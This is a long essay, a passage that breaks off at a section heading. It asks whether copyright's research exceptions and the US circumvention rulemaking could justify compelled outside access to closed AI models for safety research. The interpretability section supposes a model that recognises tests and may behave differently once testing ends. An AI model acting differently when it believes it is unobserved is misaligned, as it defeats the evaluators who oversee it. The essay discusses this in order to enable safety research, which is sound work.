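# Can copyright's research exceptions justify compelled access to AI models for safety research?

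## What research exceptions do and what outside safety researchers lack

A research exception in copyright law allows people to use a protected work for research without the owner's consent. Historians rely on such exceptions when they run programs over millions of books, and security researchers rely on them when they take software apart. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest AI models on their own servers, so outside safety researchers can test them only in ways the companies allow. Some of the reasoning behind research exceptions seems to apply to this situation too. If it does, it might support a law of compelled access, which would require developers to give access whether or not they agree.

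### What copyright forbids and what an exception allows

Copyright gives the author of an original text, picture, recording or program exclusive rights, most importantly the right to make copies. It protects how the author expresses something but not facts, ideas or methods, so anyone who buys a chemistry textbook may learn the chemistry and teach it to others. A person can learn from the book without copying it, but a computer has to make a copy.

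Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data to find patterns. A historian who wants to know when postwar novelists stopped treating divorce as a scandal, for example, needs tens of thousands of novels in a form that a program can search. Someone has to scan or download each book, convert the pages to text and store the result, and every step makes a copy. Although nobody will read these copies, and her finding is a chart that contains none of the novelists' sentences, she has still copied tens of thousands of protected works.

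Studying software leads to the same problem. Companies usually ship programs as machine code, which people can barely read. To learn how a program checks passwords, a security researcher loads it into memory, which makes a copy, and then runs a tool that translates it into readable code, which makes another. Copyright doesn't protect the method of checking passwords, but she can't get to it without copying the code around it.

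A research exception removes the legal obstacle in cases like these. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which judges apply case by case by weighing four statutory factors. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has specific exceptions for text and data mining, including one for research organisations and cultural institutions. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) notes that the directive's definition of a research organisation covers universities, institutes and similar bodies that are non-profit or serve a recognised public interest. It adds that the definition may exclude groups that combine research with advocacy, as a fair number of the people who study AI's social effects do.

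The European research exceptions require lawful access, which means the researcher must already have a legal way to reach the work, such as a subscription. An owner may also protect a work with an access control, such as encryption or a password. Section 1201 of the US copyright code bans circumvention, which means getting past such a control without the owner's authority. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt AI safety research from that ban and recommended against it. An owner may also sell access under a contract that forbids mining, but some countries have a contract override rule, which makes contract terms unenforceable where they forbid what an exception allows.

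### How a developer offers a closed model

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Outsiders use the model through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests. Either way, they open an account and accept the developer's terms. Each request goes to the developer's servers, where filters may screen it or add to it before the model computes a reply. More filters may screen the reply before the user receives the text.

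Users see only their request and the system's output. Harrington and Vermeulen mention that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Google's Gemini once added words to users' requests to make pictures of people more diverse. Anyone outside the companies who measured bias in those systems was measuring the model and this filter together, and could not separate their effects.

The developer controls the weights, the filters, how many requests a user may send, which version of the model answers and when a model is retired. OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a widely available model, and it will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on its standard API on December 11, 2026. After that date, outsiders will need a special arrangement with the company to repeat an experiment on either model. Researchers control what they ask and, for the most part, what they do with the answers. OpenAI's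 *Terms of Use* (2026) give users ownership of the output but forbid them to use it to build competing models.

The same terms forbid users to reverse engineer the models or to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The second ban is a problem for safety research because testing a safeguard usually means trying to bypass it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain similar bans and let the company suspend a user's access at any time without notice. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid users to try to extract "parameter weights", among other things. Although business customers get more service, they get no more insight into the models. OpenAI's services agreement, in the version dated May 2025, grants them "only a limited right to use the Services".

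Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, argue that terms like these in effect threaten safety researchers with bans or lawsuits. Developers do have some reason for caution, since Harrington and Vermeulen point out that a researcher probing a model for weaknesses and a criminal doing the same look alike to the developer.

OpenAI's consumer terms ban reverse engineering "except to the extent this restriction is prohibited by applicable law", and Anthropic's contain the same exception. A contract override rule that covered research on AI models would therefore take effect under both contracts without any change to their wording, but the weights would remain on the developers' servers.

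### The levels of access

How much a researcher can learn depends on how much of this arrangement she can see. Suppose a model refuses to write code to hack a bank, and she wants to know whether it lacks the skill or safety training hides it.

- With black-box access she can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. She rewords the request a thousand ways and counts how often the model complies.
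- With output probabilities she can see how close each call was. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "Sorry" stood at 55 percent and "Sure" at 40, a single request has told her what she would otherwise have to estimate from hundreds.
- With fine-tuning she can train the model further on examples of her own. She uses a few hundred harmless questions with direct answers, then repeats her request. If working attack code comes out, the skill was probably there before, since nothing in her examples taught it.
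- With internal activations she can see the numbers that the model computes between input and output. She records them during refusals and during ordinary coding tasks, and looks for traces of a solution that never reaches the text.
- With a copy of the weights she can run the model on her own machines, change any number in it and leave out the filters, and there is no account for the developer to suspend. She could also pass the copy to a criminal.
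- With information about training she can ask whether the developer removed hacking manuals from the training data. If it did, there may be little skill for the refusals to hide.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's workings and "white-box" for full access, including to its weights and activations. It classes access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results as "outside-the-box". The paper counts the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and reserves "white-box" for deeper control over the training process. A company and a researcher who agree on "grey-box access" may therefore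 still disagree about whether it includes fine-tuning.

Some of these levels of access include others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Someone with the weights can compute the output probabilities, and someone with the probabilities can do everything a black-box user can. Information about training is separate, because the weights do not include a record of what the developer left out of the data.

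A law compelling access would not have to require developers to hand over a copy of the weights. White-box access means being able to inspect a model's weights and activations, with or without holding a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe how a developer can allow this inspection through an API, which keeps the weights on its servers, or invite evaluators to its offices. Controlled use on someone else's machines, with limits on who may do what, is called structured access. Most of the realistic options lie between handing over the weights and showing nothing, although the dispute is usually described as a choice between those two.

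Most outsiders work at the black-box end of the access range. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and the evaluators it discusses are usually better placed than an academic with an ordinary account. Some of the middle levels of access have been shrinking for ordinary customers. In 2024, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, many developers sold fine-tuning through their APIs and OpenAI returned some output probabilities. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

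Access to output probabilities has also become inconsistent. In 2025, documentation from Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed these probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that the newer models no longer return the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but any customer can check this claim with one request.

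### Why interpretability needs the inside of a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, so it requires access to the model's internals. For example, a model might refuse a request because something in its computation marks the request as harmful, or marks the conversation as a test. The refusal can be worded identically in both cases, but in the second the model may behave differently once the testing is over. A researcher who sees only the model's text has to guess the reason for the refusal.

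With access to activations, she can record them over many conversations that look like tests and many that don't, and search for a pattern that separates the two groups. She then repeats the requests with that pattern suppressed. If the refusals stop, she has evidence that the pattern helped to cause them. This experiment requires both reading and changing the model's internal state, which is why Harrington and Vermeulen, following Bucknall and Trager, list inspection and modification as separate needs. Many methods also use gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly.

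Developers of commercial models commonly withhold all of this, as *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024), a survey of explanation methods, notes. It adds that methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data fail for the same reason. Some developers let evaluators read a model's written reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues rightly class that as black-box access. The reasoning is also output, and it is not guaranteed to match the computation behind it.

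Outsiders can already run such experiments on open-weight models. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung et al., 2023) nonetheless lists model internals among the things that outside scrutinizers of the leading models may need. How far findings about open-weight models apply to closed ones is an unsettled empirical question, and much of the case for compelled access depends on the answer.

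### The argument from copyright to compelled access

The argument runs as follows.

1. Society gains from some research that the owners of the material would not license. (Empirical.)
2. For that reason, the law limits what owners control. (Legal.)
3. Independent safety research on closed models has the same features. (Mostly empirical, partly legal.)
4. So the law should limit developers' control too, by making them give access. (A legal conclusion, which rests on the other three.)

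The evidence for premise 1 is what researchers have done under the exceptions that they could not have done by asking permission. But "would not license" covers two situations. The historian with her novels faces thousands of owners, most of whom wouldn't object, and she can't afford to find them all. A security tester faces a single owner who may object strongly. AI developers are few and easy to find, so the expense of asking them can't explain why safety researchers lack access. Klyman and colleagues attribute it to companies' fear of having flaws exposed, and Harrington and Vermeulen worry that developers who choose their own researchers can favour work that threatens them less. The copyright precedents that help the argument most should therefore be those in which the owner had something to lose from the findings.

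Statutes and court rulings can establish the first half of premise 2, that the law limits owners' control. It is harder to establish that the law does so "for that reason". Judges and legislators may have allowed research uses mainly because those uses don't reduce the owner's sales. If so, the argument would also have to show that opening a model does little harm to its developer. The best evidence on this point is what officials wrote when they granted or refused particular research requests.

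Premise 3 combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Controlled experiments can test whether deeper access reveals dangers that black-box testing misses. Surveys and case reports can help show whether developers already grant enough access voluntarily, and security research and incident records can help show whether wider access would help thieves and attackers. The legal part of the premise concerns what the developer could lose. Much of what a developer protects is a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A leak can permanently destroy that value, whereas a novelist still has her copyright after a historian copies her book. Rulings on when a state may force a company to disclose trade secrets are more relevant here than anything in copyright law.

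Even if all three premises hold, the argument needs one more step, because an exception permits researchers to act, while compelled access imposes a duty on developers. Whether a reason for the permission is also a reason for the duty is a question of legal theory. The best evidence on how such a duty would work in practice comes from laws that already force companies in other fields to open their systems or data to outsiders.

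## Statutes and court rulings: the tests a research use must pass

Section 107 of the US copyright code, which sets out fair use, names scholarship and research among the purposes that can make a use fair, but a copy isn't lawful merely because a researcher made it. The four factors that a court has to weigh are:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts look closely at whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original or adds something new.
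2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than works that are mainly factual or functional.
3. The amount copied, compared with the work as a whole.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

This list leaves judges a lot of room, so what it means for research depends on a handful of cases.

### Searching and mining books

Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries in 2004 and gave the libraries copies of the scans. In 2008 a group of universities set up HathiTrust to pool their copies. The pool grew to more than ten million works from about eighty member institutions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued because the libraries had not asked for permission.

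HathiTrust let anyone search its whole collection. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, a search of books still in copyright returned only the page numbers where a term appeared and the number of times it appeared on each page. A historian studying divorce in postwar novels could learn that the word "divorce" appears six times on page 112 of one novel, but she would have to find the book to read that page.

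In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that libraries' copying of books to build a full-text search index was fair use. The Laboratorium's *Google Books Round 86* (2014), a law professor's commentary, explains the court's view that authors write books to be read, so making them searchable gives them a new function. Because of that new function, the creative nature of the books counted for little. The libraries had copied every page, which would ordinarily weigh against fair use, but Authors Alliance's *HathiTrust Wins Big Victory for Authors in Authors Guild Case* (2014) reports that the court found this "reasonably necessary" for the index.

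On market harm, the guild argued that the libraries could have paid for a licence to make the books searchable, so every unpaid scan cost an author a fee. AI developers could make the same kind of argument. The court replied to the guild that the only losses that count under this factor are sales lost because the new use replaces the original, and an index doesn't replace a novel. If lost fees for the disputed use counted, copyright owners would win on this factor every time, since any user could in principle have paid.

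The same ruling allowed HathiTrust to give full texts to people whose disabilities keep them from reading print. The judges didn't consider this use transformative, since a blind student reads a novel for the same reasons as anyone else. They still held that it was fair use, partly because publishers sold so few books in accessible formats.

A year later the court decided the guild's case against Google, which had by then scanned more than twenty million books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*. Google's use was harder to excuse because it was a commercial company and showed searchers "snippets" of text, each about an eighth of a page. To prevent anyone from piecing a book together, it showed at most three snippets for each search term and permanently blocked one page in ten.

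*Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) lists five arguments from the authors, including Google's commercial motives, lost revenue from licensing search, and the risk that hackers would steal the scans and put them online. The Second Circuit rejected all five. It accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, and gave the example of a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. If he finds the year, 1921, in a snippet, he may not buy the biography. But copyright doesn't protect the biographer from losing that sale, because the year is a fact and she doesn't own it.

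The hacking argument closely resembles AI developers' main objection to sharing weights. The judges accepted the argument in principle but rejected it on the evidence, which showed that Google kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet and protected them as it protected its own secrets. A research group that stored its copies carelessly would have had a weaker claim to fair use.

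Neither case settles the second half of premise 2, which concerns why the law limits owners' control. In both cases the research was valuable and cost authors very little, so both reasons supported the same result. The software cases are more useful because the owners stood to lose substantial sums.

### Studying and reusing software

In the early 1990s Accolade, a small game company, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. Sega offered a licence that would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games, and Accolade turned it down. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, translated the machine code into a readable form, and compared the three programs to find the interface rules they shared. They described these rules in a manual that contained none of Sega's code, and Accolade used the manual to write its own games.

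Sega sued over the copies Accolade's engineers made while taking Sega's programs apart. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that taking a program apart is fair use if it is the only way to reach the unprotected ideas and functions inside and the person has a legitimate reason to want them. Copyright did not cover the rules for making a cartridge work in Sega's Genesis console. If nobody could copy the code to read it, Sega would in effect own those rules too, which under US law would require a patent.

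Sega v. Accolade is the best US precedent for premise 2. Sega lost even though it had refused acceptable terms and faced a new competitor. The court expected Accolade's games to take some sales from Sega's but regarded this as ordinary competition from new works.

How the researcher got the code also matters. In *Atari v. Nintendo*, decided the same year, Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's unpublished lockout program from the Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari needed it for a lawsuit. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, agreed that reverse engineering can be fair use but said the user must have an authorised copy, and Atari lost. A researcher who worked on stolen weights would be in Atari's position. Congress has since banned the circumvention of digital locks, so anyone who breaks one to reach a program may need an exemption as well as fair use.

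*Google v. Oracle* (2021) is about reusing code rather than studying it. When Google built Android, it copied about 11,500 lines of Java, a programming platform that Oracle later acquired, so that the millions of programmers who knew Java could write for phones without learning new commands. The copied lines were "declaring" code, which names the tasks a programmer can call on, and Google wrote its own code to perform those tasks. The Supreme Court ruled for Google six to two. It reasoned that these lines were more functional than most code, that Google had taken only what it needed to let programmers use their skills on a new kind of device, and that Java's owner had been badly placed to succeed in smartphones. The Court also said that courts should weigh the public benefits of the copying against the owner's losses. That helps research uses in general, though the benefit in this case came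 from new products rather than new knowledge.

AI developers may also fear losing customers if outsiders find something embarrassing. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court said that when a parody or a harsh review destroys demand for a work, the loss does not count as market harm under copyright law. The loss counts only if the use replaces the work in its market. If that reasoning applies to safety research, a developer couldn't object to a study on the ground that it might drive customers away.

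But a contract can take away much of what *Sega* allows. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering, even though fair use might otherwise have permitted it. The ban on reverse engineering in a developer's terms of use could have the same effect.

European law is stricter with owners on this point. Under the EU's software directive, a person with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works to learn the ideas behind it, and contract terms that forbid this are void. The leading case is *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). World Programming bought a learning edition of SAS's statistics software, ran it, watched what it did and wrote a program that did the same. The EU's Court of Justice held that SAS could not use its licence to prevent such study. Such rules are probably why OpenAI's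 and Anthropic's terms ban reverse engineering only as far as the law permits.

The SAS ruling comes close to establishing a right to black-box testing that the owner's terms can't override. But customers of a closed model don't have a copy of it, so it is doubtful that they qualify. World Programming never saw SAS's source code, and the ruling did not require SAS to disclose it.

### The European mining exceptions

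Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research, as long as they have lawful access to the works. They must store the copies with "an appropriate level of security", and may keep them to verify results. Copyright owners may take measures to secure their networks and databases, but no more than that goal requires. An organisation loses its status if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its findings. A university group funded by an AI developer could therefore still use Article 3, unless the developer controlled the group and saw its results first.

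Article 4 allows anyone, including a company, to mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. An owner can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine. For material on the open web, a machine-readable notice, which a crawler can detect automatically, is an appropriate way to do this.

Article 7 overrides contract terms that forbid mining allowed under Article 3, but not terms that forbid mining allowed under Article 4. A publisher can't use a contract to stop a university from mining the journals it subscribes to, but it can stop a company from doing so.

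The directive's Article 3 exception, which owners can't opt out of, doesn't cover computer programs, though Article 4 does. It is unsettled whether a model's weights are a program, a database or something that copyright doesn't protect at all. If courts treated them as a program, a university that wanted to mine them would have to rely on Article 4, and the developer could opt out.

The best-known dispute over what counts as "scientific research" concerns LAION, a German non-profit that published a free dataset of nearly six billion links to online images, each with a text description. LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that each one matched its description. Robert Kneschke sued because these downloads included one of his photographs, which LAION took from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms banned automated downloads.

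In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Germany's version of Article 3. It described scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. The court held that preparatory work that discovers nothing by itself, such as making a list of images and captions, counts if its purpose is to make later discoveries possible. It gave weight to LAION's publishing the dataset free of charge. It did not think that companies' use of the dataset to train commercial models made the work less scientific, and Kneschke had not shown that a company controlled LAION. The Hamburg appeals court upheld the result in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The appeals court also held that LAION could rely on the general mining exception, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have read the agency's ban,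 which was in ordinary prose.

This reading is favorable to safety researchers. Much of their work is building test sets and measuring tools for others to use, and on the Hamburg courts' view that is research even before it produces any findings. But LAION could easily get the photograph, because the agency displayed it to the public.

### Britain, Japan and the three-step test

Section 29A of Britain's copyright act, in force since 2014, is narrower than Article 3 because it covers only non-commercial research. It is broader because anyone with lawful access may use it, including independent researchers who don't belong to a research organisation. Researchers may not pass their copies on to anyone else without permission, but contract terms that forbid the copying are unenforceable.

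Japan's Article 30-4, which took effect in 2019, permits any use whose purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings that a work expresses. A company may copy novels to study their grammar, but not for its staff to read. The article does not require lawful access, and it covers commercial uses and people who are not researchers. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has said that it also covers reverse engineering of software. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The agency's standard example of such harm is copying a database for analysis without paying, when its owner sells it for that purpose. A developer that sold research access to its models could make a similar complaint about researchers who got it for free.

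Treaties constrain all of these laws. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property contain a three-step test. A country may make exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. In 2000 a WTO panel explained that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation when the uses it permits compete with the ways owners ordinarily earn money from the work. The test limits the exceptions a country may make for researchers but does not require a country to make any.

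### The rulings on training AI models

Since 2025, US courts have begun to decide whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted works. These cases concern copying by developers, not safety research on the resulting models, but they are the newest evidence of how judges weigh purpose, access and harm when the technology is AI. Some writers argue that developers who rely on copyright exceptions owe access in return, but none of these courts had to consider that legal theory.

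In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup examined three uses separately, as Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains: training the models, scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, and keeping a central library of pirated books. He held that training on lawfully obtained books and scanning the printed ones were fair use, but keeping the pirated library was not. He refused Anthropic an early appeal, and Mondaq's *District court refuses to certify fair use decision for early appellate review* describes his concern that Anthropic had downloaded millions of unauthorised works and stored them permanently. Anthropic then settled with a class of authors and publishers for $1.5 billion.

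Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). According to the synopsis, he found Meta's use "highly transformative" and ruled for the company, although the creative nature of the books favoured the authors. Meta had also used pirated libraries, but Chhabria didn't treat the downloads as a separate use, since their ultimate purpose was training.

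Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he thought that a model could flood the market with competing books and that this would often make training unlawful. These authors had produced too little evidence of it. Contreras (2026), in lecture slides, summarizes the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the other side. In June 2026 the authors asked to appeal the part about pirated downloads. The judge decided in July that they must wait until the issue can be appealed together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

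The only appeals court to have ruled on AI training is the Third Circuit, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are free for anyone to use. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each case. According to the ruling, a contractor produced about 25,000 training memos for Ross, and its writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the legal questions in them. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages from opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant".

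On September 29, 2026, the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of 2,243 of them was not fair. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) analyzes the reasoning factor by factor. Ross pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote, but the judges focused on the product's purpose rather than the training step. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find law, so the purpose had hardly changed. The judges distinguished Google Books because that search tool could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw.

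They also explained why *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle* did not help Ross. In those cases the copying was necessary to reach functional elements that copyright doesn't protect. Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. Brinsa adds that Ross tried to log in to Westlaw with an investor's account after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and that the court counted this against Ross to the extent good faith still matters.

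The necessity requirement in this ruling is the main concern for safety researchers. A court that applied it to them would ask why they could not use an open-weight model instead, and would not accept convenience as a reason. They would need evidence that closed models differ in ways that matter to safety.

The ruling may not last in its present form, because Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes Ross as saying that the three judges "asked the wrong question" throughout. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The decision is also narrow. The court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, and Law360's *3rd Circ.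 AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that it was not about generative AI.

The Third Circuit is not generally hostile to fair use. In another 2026 case, an organisation sued UpCodes for publishing its privately written technical standards, which had become part of the law. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* reports that the Third Circuit upheld a finding that UpCodes would probably win on fair use.

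### The criteria these laws share

The same seven criteria come up repeatedly, although no single law contains them all as strict conditions.

| Criterion | US fair use | EU Article 3 | UK section 29A | Japan Article 30-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A new purpose helps a great deal | Scientific research | Non-commercial research | Anything except enjoying the work's expression |
| Beneficiary | Anyone, including companies | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone |
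| Lawful access | Not in the statute, but judges have counted piracy and deceit against users | Required | Required | Not required |
| Amount needed | What the purpose reasonably requires, even whole works | Copies made in order to mine | Copies made for computer analysis | The extent necessary for the purpose |
| Security | Judges have considered the risk of theft | Appropriate level of security | No passing the copy on without permission | No specific rule |
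| No market substitute | Often decisive | Through the three-step test | Mainly through the limit to non-commercial research | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| No override by contract | No general rule, and courts have enforced bans on reverse engineering | Contrary terms unenforceable | Contrary terms unenforceable | No express rule |

Suppose that a university group asks to run interpretability experiments on a closed model. Its purpose would count in its favour, because the developer sells the model's answers and the group wants to know why the model gives them. The group would qualify as a beneficiary everywhere. A published finding about how the model recognises tests wouldn't replace the model for subscribers. A leaked copy of the weights would be a substitute, but the security criterion already covers that risk, and structured access might meet that criterion better than a copy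 on the university's own servers. How much access the group needs depends on its experiment, and Ross's defeat suggests that the group should be ready to justify each level of access.

The group fails the lawful access test. Any account it has gives it lawful access to the developer's service, but not to the weights. The historian easily meets this criterion because her library bought the novels or can borrow them, whereas no university can buy or borrow the weights of a closed model. Japan doesn't impose this condition, but the group would still have nothing to copy there.

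Article 3 and section 29A excuse copying, but a researcher who uses structured access may not need to make a copy. An exception might therefore not help her even if it explicitly covered model weights.

### Whether an owner must help

In all these cases the user already had the material or could get it without the owner's help. HathiTrust's members owned the books, Accolade bought its cartridges in a shop and LAION downloaded a picture from a public website. The courts decided whether to excuse what the user had done. No court ordered an owner to hand anything over, since none of the defendants had asked for that.

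One US court addressed this point in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The program's defenders argued that people couldn't make fair use of films without such tools. The Second Circuit replied that fair use had never guaranteed access to a work by a person's preferred method or in its original format, and that a critic could still film the screen with a camera. Given *Corley*, the same court's later rulings for HathiTrust and Google, which already had the books, shouldn't be read as support for a right to obtain them.

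European law goes further on technical locks. Article 7 of the 2019 directive incorporates part of an older rule on them. If a lock prevents someone from using the research mining exception and the owner does not act voluntarily, the member state must ensure that the owner provides the means to use it. Germany allows the beneficiary to sue the owner for those means. A publisher that sells a university an encrypted database may therefore have to supply a version that the university's software can read.

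This duty to help comes from copyright law, so research exceptions can require something of owners. But it applies only to people who already have legal access to the work. The publisher owes nothing to a university that never subscribed, and a developer that has never offered anyone access to its weights would likewise owe researchers nothing.

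## The US Copyright Office record: two research requests decided in 2024

In a single proceeding in 2024, the US Copyright Office considered two requests from researchers. University researchers wanted to share collections of books and films for text and data mining, and they got part of what they asked for. People who test AI models for bias and other faults wanted protection from the ban on circumvention, and the Office recommended against granting it. The court cases left open whether research is allowed because it is valuable or because it does copyright owners little harm. Comparing the two requests helps to answer that question, because the same officials applied the same tests to both.

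### The ban on circumvention

Congress passed Section 1201 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 because it worried that people would use digital technology to copy works almost perfectly and on a vast scale. The section gives legal backing to the digital locks that owners put on their works. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a lock, without the copyright owner's authority. The lock has to control access to a copyrighted work, which means that in ordinary use a person needs something the owner has authorised, such as a password or a decryption key, to get to the work.

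A person can break this ban without infringing anyone's copyright. Suppose the historian who studies divorce buys ten thousand novels as encrypted e-books. After *HathiTrust*, mining them is probably fair use, but she has to decrypt them first, and section 1201 forbids that. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every novel separately, she could owe at least $2 million.

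The section also bans trafficking, which means supplying tools or services for circumvention. The government can't exempt anyone from this ban, as the Federal Register's *exemption to prohibition on circumvention of copyright protection systems for access control* (2021) explains. The historian may therefore get permission to decrypt her novels, but a company that sold her the software to do it would still risk a lawsuit.

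Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into section 1201, including two for researchers. A person who studies encryption may break the encryption on a copy she obtained lawfully if she first made a good-faith effort to get permission, even if the copyright owner refused. A person who tests the security of a computer, however, needs authorisation from its owner or operator. Congress let researchers proceed despite a copyright owner's refusal, but not despite a computer owner's or operator's. The developer of a closed model is usually in both positions, since it claims rights in the software and controls the servers that run it.

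### The three-yearly rulemaking

Congress also set up a procedure for temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them by regulation. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation in the ninth proceeding, calls the procedure a "fail-safe" for lawful uses that the ban would otherwise prevent. The first proceeding, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 Register Shira Perlmutter recommended more than two dozen.

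The people who want an exemption have the burden of proof. According to the final rule from the U.S. Copyright Office (2024), they need a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that their claims are more likely true than not. They have to establish four things:

1. The class includes works that copyright protects.
2. At least some of the uses they want to make are lawful under copyright law, usually because they are fair use.
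3. The inability to get past access controls is hurting those uses, or probably will within three years.
4. The ban on circumvention causes that harm.

The Register also weighs factors listed in the statute, including how the ban affects criticism, teaching and research, and how circumvention affects the market for the works. If something other than the ban causes the harm, such as a high price or a contract, an exemption would not cure it and the request fails.

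An exemption lasts three years. Its users can ask to renew it through a short process, and the Office usually agrees unless opponents produce new evidence or the law has changed. Anyone who wants to widen an exemption has to prove the case for the expansion.

### The security research exemption

The AI request was modeled on a temporary exemption for security research. The Librarian first granted that exemption in 2015 for certain kinds of devices, including cars, voting machines and consumer products, and dropped the list of devices in 2018. The current wording, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, covers computer programs in general.

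The circumvention must be "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research", which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The researcher must work in a setting designed to avoid harming anyone, use what she learns mainly to make the devices or their users safer, and not handle it in a way that helps people infringe copyright. She doesn't need the software company's consent, so a carmaker can't invoke section 1201 to stop her from unlocking the program that controls the brakes in her own car.

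Two limits matter for AI research. The first is that the researcher must either use a device she lawfully acquired or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer on which the program runs. A researcher studying the software in her own car meets this condition, but a subscription to a chatbot doesn't make the developer's server her device.

The exemption also depends on what the researcher is looking for. Suppose a phone maker installs a small language model on its phones in encrypted form. A researcher who decrypts the model on her own phone to find out whether a malicious message could make it leak the owner's contacts is probably looking for a security flaw. If she wants to know whether it writes worse references for people with foreign names, she is studying bias, and the exemption may not protect her. An exemption for AI research could matter for the bias study, because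 the lock is on a copy of the model that she already has on her phone.

The security exemption doesn't protect anyone from other laws. If a tester breaks into a server, she may be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, even if she hasn't violated section 1201.

### Class 3: other universities may use a collection but not take a copy

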